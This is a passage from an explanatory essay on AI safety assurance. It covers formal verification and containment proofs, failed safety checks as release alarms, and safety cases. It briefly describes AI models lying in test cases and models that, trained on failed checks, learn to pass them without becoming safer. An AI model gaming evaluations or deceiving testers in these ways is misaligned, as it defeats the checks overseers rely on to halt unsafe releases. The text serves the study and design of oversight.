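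By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for that plan into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a promising place to start because formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks in an earlier American programme, where testers targeted real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The main difficulty was the effort of writing the proofs, which AI can now reduce.

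Proofs about the software around an AI system, rather than about the model itself, can also hold however capable the system becomes. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked guarantee that covers every action an AI system could output, provided the modelled actions match their real effects.

As AI reduces the work of producing proofs, the verifier becomes the easiest of the three parts to supply. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. The programme therefore also funds ways for people to find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in formal models.

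### Alarms and minimum requirements

A measure that can't certify a system as safe may still justify halting its release. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a check flags half of those but only 1% of the safe ones. It flags 50 unsafe systems and 9 safe ones, so failing the check raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 85%. Of the 941 systems that pass, 50 are unsafe, so passing lowers the probability only to about 5%. A regulator could reasonably halt a release because a system failed the check, but would need much more evidence than a pass to approve one.

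Dalrymple and colleagues accept this use of testing. Testers can find an example of unsafe behaviour that justifies halting training or deployment, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Navaie adds that the cases a system fails are more informative than its score, because a safety claim must rule out failures of that kind. An alarm should therefore report the failed cases along with the score.

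Using several checks helps even when their misses are correlated. If failing any one check stops a release, the system is in effect judged by its lowest score rather than its average, and the joint miss rate can never be higher than that of the best single check. Adding checks can raise more false alarms, but three checks that each flag 1% of safe systems will together flag at most 3%.

A failed check loses its value as an alarm if developers can simply try again. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 50% chance of passing a check, and its developers make a trivial change after each failure and rerun the check. If the results are independent, the agent has an 87.5% chance of passing within three attempts. A later pass shouldn't cancel an earlier failure unless the developers have found and fixed the cause. Training the agent on the failed cases until it passes would be worse, because it might learn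 to pass without becoming safer.

Even a weak threshold can be worth keeping as a minimum requirement. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a poor certificate but a defensible minimum, because a company shouldn't release a model that lies in more than half of the test cases, whatever its other scores. A fixed limit is also harder to argue around than an overall judgement.

Clymer and colleagues recommend turning safety cases into hard standards where appropriate, because hard standards are more objective. Feakins and colleagues object that rigid rules defeat the purpose of an argument tailored to one system. Both concerns can be met if breaching a fixed limit can block a release, but approval still requires a complete safety case. Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to keep checking a case after approval and to revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines the case. An alarm during use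 could trigger that review, as long as the company can still restrict the system or shut it down.
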